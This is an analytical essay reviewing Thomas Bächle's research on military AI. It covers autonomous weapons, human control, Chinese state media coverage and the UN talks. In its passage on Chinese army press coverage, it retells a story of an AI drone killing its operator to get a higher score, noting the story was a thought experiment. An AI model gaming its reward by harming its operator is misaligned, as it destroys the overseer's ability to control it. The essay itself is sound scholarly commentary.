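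The two figures measure different things. Total economic activity usually includes suppliers and employees' spending, while market size counts sales. One figure also covers a single country and the other the world. The gap may still be large, but these figures do not show how large.

The death figures also make a poor comparison. The American figure includes suicides and comes from civilian life, and the editors give no count of people killed with the help of military AI. Such a count would be hard to make, because people selected as targets by software usually die from ordinary bombs. Present harm also does not determine future risk. Nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945, and few people would conclude that they deserve less attention than pistols. The figures do support the more modest point that public attention does not follow the number of victims.

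### Violence without borders

In the fourth reflection, the editors argue that autonomous weapons make violence harder to confine to a place, a period or a recognised army. After 2001, the United States claimed the right to attack terrorist groups wherever they were. Drones let a state do this without troops on the ground or a declaration of war, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Much of the technology is software with civilian uses, and armed groups can download it. The algorithms that select targets closely resemble those that recommend content on social media.

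Lavender, the Israeli system that Bächle also discusses in his surveillance essay, reportedly gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Someone has to choose a cut-off score, and if an officer lowers it, the list of enemies grows although nobody in Gaza has done anything different. In their chapter of the book, Jeremy Packer and Joshua Reeves go further and argue that a system built to find enemies will always find more. The editors add that the promise of precise strikes can increase people's sense of threat, because it makes hidden enemies seem everywhere.

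A search found no journal reviews of the book. The bookseller Abbey's prints an endorsement from Tero Karppi of the University of Toronto, who sees a "chilling paradox" in that the weapons and the proposals for controlling them come from the same technical way of thinking. The editors cite Karppi's work in their introduction.

### Military AI in Chinese state media

Bächle's own chapter, written with Xiran Liu, partly fills the gap left by the 2022 paper, because he and Liu translated their Chinese sources themselves. They wanted to know how state media present military AI to readers in China. They searched People's Daily Online, the Communist Party's news portal, and other state media for "military AI", "autonomous weapon" and "unmanned system", and read around 50 articles from 2017 to 2024, including news reports, opinion pieces and commentaries.

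The subject rarely came up. Searches on the portal for terms such as "military AI" produced fewer than 20 articles a year. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with over 220 million users, a question about what attitude to take towards lethal autonomous weapons had received one answer.

Bächle and Liu identify four themes. Chinese state media are cautious about military AI and do not endorse autonomous weapons. This caution increased between 2018 and 2024. The caution helps present China as a responsible power. Journalists write as observers of what other countries do and say little about China's own systems.

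The army's newspaper shows the change over time. In November 2018 it called military AI a "double-edged sword", but later that month, after President Xi Jinping had urged scientists to explore AI boldly, it warned that "excessive worry" could hold the technology back. By September 2023 the dangers dominated its coverage. One article opened with the story of an AI drone that killed its operator to get a higher score. An American colonel had told the story at a conference in Britain, but had since explained that it was a thought experiment. The story fits the book's theme of fact mixing with fiction better than Bächle and Liu point out.

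The United States is the main target of criticism. By a rough count, at least a third of the portal's articles on military AI in 2023 and 2024 focused on American actions. In a 2024 headline, the portal asked whether Ukraine had become a testing ground for US AI weapons. An article about a new military AI centre in South Africa, a friendly country, was encouraging and did not mention risks.

Bächle and Liu also warn of a translation error. The Chinese word *zizhu* (自主) can mean "autonomous" or "independent", and its position in a phrase determines what it describes. *Zizhu yanfa wuqi* (自主研发武器) means developing weapons independently, without relying on other countries, while *yanfa zizhu wuqi* (研发自主武器) means developing autonomous weapons. State media often use the first expression with pride, and a careless foreign reader could mistake it for an announcement of autonomous weapons.

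The study is presented as preliminary and acknowledges some of its limits. It concedes that the single South African article is only anecdotal, and that secrecy may explain the silence about Chinese weapons just as well as a media strategy. It has no comparable sample from American media, which may write about China in much the same way. Its search terms came from UN and Red Cross documents, but Chinese officers often speak of "intelligentised" warfare instead, so the search may have missed articles in which they are more enthusiastic.

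Bächle and Liu suggest that the contradiction between the cautious articles and China's investment in military AI may itself be a form of psychological warfare. Research by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, whom they cite, offers a simpler explanation. Zeng argues that China's approach to AI is not a single plan directed from the top, and that domestic groups mostly compete for money and resources with little awareness of the wider geopolitical picture. If so, an editor who warns of killer robots and an engineer who builds drone swarms may simply be doing different jobs. Bächle and Liu reply that current tensions make central direction more likely, but they do not show that anyone coordinated the coverage with the weapons programmes.

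## Machine autonomy and human control

Bächle questioned the word "autonomy" before he studied how governments define autonomous weapons. In 2017 he and Caja Thimm gave a talk on autonomy as a challenge for media theory, and in 2018 they published a chapter on autonomous systems as an ethical challenge in a book on machine ethics. HIIG also lists his 2019 chapter on invasive surveillance and the loss of autonomy, whose title includes the question "die es nie gab?" ("which never existed?"), so he had doubts about the autonomy of people as well as machines.

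In *Infrastrukturen der Autonomie*, a workshop report, Bächle and Bösel (2021) describe autonomy as a label that people attach to so many technologies that it has become very unspecific. It can refer to self-steering drones, automation in general or simply artificial intelligence.

### Autonomy as a relation

Bächle (2023) sets out his own view in *The age of machine autonomy*, an essay for HIIG's blog. He begins with what engineers mean by "autonomy". An automatic system reacts to a threshold, as a thermostat does. An automated system follows detailed rules people wrote in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations nobody planned for step by step. Bächle accepts that the difference is real and that a popular word helps engineers, politicians and the public talk to each other.

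Philosophers also use the word "autonomy" for free will and rational choice. By that standard, the debate ends with the predictable answer that machines are not autonomous. Bächle considers the question of whether they are autonomous largely useless because it treats autonomy as something a being either has or lacks. He prefers to see it as an effect of relations. People can act autonomously only because they have a body, a language and laws, and the laws protect their freedom partly by limiting it. Machines also depend on things outside themselves. A drone may find a target after it loses radio contact, but only because engineers trained its software, somebody charged its battery and a commander released it.

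Bächle uses the distinction that the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues draw between self-sufficiency (looking after oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). He agrees with them that "autonomous system" is strictly speaking a misnomer, because nothing has either quality completely. He attributes autonomy to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

This last step needs more support. People call a country independent even if it imports its food, and engineers can usefully compare how long two drones work without an operator. Bächle himself compares degrees of autonomy when he calls the humanoid robot with social features the most autonomous artificial agent there is. He reasons that its body and face let it form more relations with its surroundings. But an officer would probably call a drone more autonomous if it needed fewer connections, such as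 a radio link. The essay does not explain which relations increase autonomy and which reduce it, as a relational theory must.

### Self-awareness and the missing off switch

In the fifth reflection of the 2025 volume, Bächle and Bareis apply this view to weapons. They use the term "autonomy effects" to describe how machines come to be seen as autonomous through the networks they work in and the way people talk about them. Christoph Ernst's chapter in the book supports their argument with the example of the "combat cloud", a network in which aircraft, sensors and command posts constantly exchange data and no single aircraft is a self-contained fighting machine.

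The two editors also accuse governments of defining autonomy to suit their purposes. Their examples come from the 2018 Geneva talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. They quote a German position paper that made the ability to learn and develop self-awareness "an indispensable attribute" of autonomy. They call this absurd but suspect that it had a rhetorical use, since a rule limited to self-aware weapons would not cover any weapon that an army has today.

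Bächle and Bareis's second example is China's condition that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The quotation closely matches the Chinese text in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, but the editors leave out the other four features on China's list. In a newer working paper for the same talks, China (2022) instead used the five features to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones. A weapon with an off switch can therefore count as autonomous under the newer paper, which the editors do not mention when they discuss the example.

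Their suspicion still has some basis, because in the copy published by the United Nations (2022), China suggests using the protocol on blinding lasers as a model only for systems with all five features.

Others besides Germany and China also proposed unusual definitions. The United Nations summary of the April 2018 talks listed suggestions ranging from a rule-based system that can switch into an autonomous mode to one that understands a commander's broader intent. Delegates also discussed whether weapons with a manual override belonged in the talks. This supports the editors' point that the word had no settled meaning, but some delegates may simply have been confused.

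### The person in the loop

Many governments and campaigners want to guarantee "meaningful human control", whatever the machine is called. This requires an operator who understands what is happening and can change it, not just one who is present. Bächle and Bareis take up this demand in their sixth reflection, arguing that anyone who imagines a weapon also imagines a version of the human who uses it.

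Military writers usually distinguish three positions. A person "in the loop" starts an action, and a person "on the loop" can prevent or abort it. When people are "out of the loop", the system no longer needs their control, though somebody usually still monitors it. In the 2023 essay, Bächle reads these positions as describing a relationship between people and machines rather than the machine alone.

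An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a list is formally in the loop, but if the screen shows only a name and a score, the officer has little to judge and may just confirm what the software recommends. Bächle and Bareis write that the human in such debates is often there only "pro forma", and that this formal presence makes an otherwise autonomous machine seem more legitimate. They want researchers to study people and machines together. That would mean asking how much time operators have, what they can see, how often they reject a recommendation and what happens to them when they do.

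The editors also ask why human control should matter so much for these weapons. They quote the legal scholar Noam Lubell, who says that people who want better human control "need to explain why", and observe that critics do not insist on it as strongly for landmines. This comparison helps them less than it seems to, because a major objection to anti-personnel mines, which most states have joined a 1997 treaty to ban, was that they cannot tell a soldier from a child. That objection is already about a weapon going off without anyone judging the victim.

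### The augmented soldier

Bächle's work on the "super soldier" examines an extreme case of the joint system, in which the machine is part of the soldier's equipment or even body. He presented it at a conference in The Hague in October 2023. In his abstract, printed in the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), he describes an enhanced soldier as one whose performance an army improves by biological, neurological or technical means. His examples include exoskeletons, prostheses and augmented reality, which adds digital information to what the wearer sees. The programmes he examines include the German army's "Infanterist der Zukunft" ("infantryman of the future").

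The talk became a book chapter. Bächle (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, treats thinking as something that happens between a body and its environment, and not only in the head. The interface is therefore more than a screen that delivers facts to a finished mind. In the conference abstract he identifies three things to examine:

- how the computer represents the environment to the soldier's senses;
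- how the soldier and the system begin and maintain their connection;
- what the system itself can do to the environment.

A soldier's headset might, for example, outline a distant figure in red, sound an alert and send the figure's position to a drone. The soldier did not decide what counts as suspicious, and may react to the red outline before any conscious thought. Bächle draws here on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that much cognition, in people and machines, takes place without consciousness.

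He applies the theory to decisions and skills, situational awareness (a soldier's grasp of what is going on nearby), and prediction. Soldiers who always follow a marked route may forget how to read the ground, although they may also learn to handle more information. A display can reveal someone behind a wall and still draw attention away from a person the software missed. If the headset shows where a man will probably walk next, he may look like a threat before he has done anything.

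In law and ethics, responsibility usually depends on what a person knew and intended, which is harder to judge if the headset supplied the knowledge and hurried the decision. Bächle calls responsibility, control and accountability a "reassuring foundation" that often fails to match how people and machines act together. He also asks whether the augmented soldier is still a human soldier or has become a weapon. The answer would have legal consequences, because the laws of war protect wounded soldiers but not damaged equipment, and many states have to review new weapons before using them.

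His argument makes simple accounts of blame less plausible, but it does not establish who should answer for a wrongful death. If agency is spread across a soldier, a headset and a network, each person involved could blame the others. A court can still hold a commander responsible for issuing untested headsets and a manufacturer for hiding their error rate, even if the soldier had little chance to notice the mistake.

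The theory also needs tests with soldiers. Researchers could give some of them false labels in an exercise and count how many labels they corrected. The evidence so far is mostly indirect and comes from medicine. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* makes a similar argument about brain implants, which might direct soldiers' thoughts while leaving them feeling in control. It mentions patients with deep-brain stimulation who reported feeling "like a machine". A headset is a much weaker intervention than electrodes in the brain, so the comparison is limited.

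At the conference in The Hague, Tine Molendijk, Lonneke Peperkamp and Sofie van der Maarel, who study military ethics and technology, considered how the change from flying armed drones remotely to only supervising autonomous ones might affect the people involved. They concluded that supervisors might feel less burdened by life-or-death decisions but would still see their targets closely on a screen and would probably face new problems. They inferred this from a study of American drone personnel because they lacked direct evidence about supervisors.

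Bächle has also discussed these subjects in talks. At a public science night in Berlin in June 2025, he asked whether autonomous weapons are reality, fiction or both. In February 2026, he and Ernst gave a talk called "The Promise of Platformisation in Military AI". The title suggests a move from the individual soldier to the shared software that connects many soldiers. In March, he spoke about human-machine configurations at the armed forces university in Hamburg, under the title "Wann hört Intelligenz auf, natürlich zu sein?" ("When does intelligence stop being natural?").

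### Which weapons already exist

Bächle and Bareis write that fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" are largely a conceptual possibility. But under the much looser US definition they also quote, the Phalanx gun already counts as autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018), a paper from the German government's Federal Academy for Security Policy, gives another example, Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks radar installations.

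The editors' statement is therefore defensible for the extreme case but misleading as a description of autonomous weapons in general. It is also nearly as restrictive as the Chinese definition they criticise.

Their advice to look beyond the self-contained machine has held up better. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already part of intelligence, targeting and decision support in armies around the world. According to press reports cited in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude in early 2026 to assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran. Anthropic had refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. OpenAI's head of national security defended the new contract by saying its models would run only in the cloud and so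 could not be built directly into weapons. But a model running in the cloud can still affect which targets a commander considers.

The editors treat AI "going rogue" mainly as a trope from films and campaigns. They add that most people cannot understand how these systems work, which encourages the idea that networked machines could take on a life of their own. This helps to explain the fear but does not show whether it is justified.

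### Fixed definitions and rules for control

There is a strong case for regulating autonomous weapons by a fixed definition. Engineers need to know whether a weapon is legal before they build it, commanders need to know before they use it, and inspectors need something they can check. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines these weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition avoids the question of whether a machine thinks. At the Geneva talks, Argentina asked for a precise definition and Italy considered one central to all further work, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*.

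If no machine is strictly autonomous, as Bächle's theory holds, a manufacturer could argue that a ban on autonomous weapons does not apply to its product. Lawmakers can avoid this if they define the banned weapons by their functions, just as a speed limit sets a maximum speed without defining recklessness.

His approach is more useful for systems that such a definition leaves out. A system that recommends targets while an officer gives the order falls outside the Red Cross wording, even if the officer approves every recommendation. To cover it, a lawmaker could set requirements for the people as well as the machine, such as enough time to decide, independent information about the target and a working means of stopping the attack. iPRAW, an international panel of experts on regulating autonomous weapons, made a similar proposal in Geneva. It said that trying to separate automation from autonomy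 could be a distraction, and asked governments to agree on minimum requirements for human control, including that operators understand the situation and can intervene. A law could use a fixed definition for the weapons it bans and standards of human control for the rest. Bächle and Bareis do not say how much time or information would be enough.

In the 2025 volume, they call the UN talks "gridlocked", partly because of confused terms and deliberate vagueness. ICT4Peace (2018), which follows the talks, provides some evidence for this, reporting that some opponents of immediate new rules cited the lack of a common understanding as a reason to keep talking. But *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that five states rejected new law in April 2018. The Berlin foreign policy institute SWP (2022) noted that Russia regarded meaningful human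 control as indispensable and still opposed extending international law, so a clearer vocabulary would not have removed that opposition.

Hiebert, writing before the talks' three-year mandate expired, thought the talks might be nearing their end. A review conference in November 2026 was to decide what to do with the draft text. At a separate summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries had signed a joint declaration, and the United States and China had not. Hiebert urged middle powers, such as those that signed in Spain, to work out a code of conduct and an accountability framework anyway, and to preserve them until the military powers see their value.
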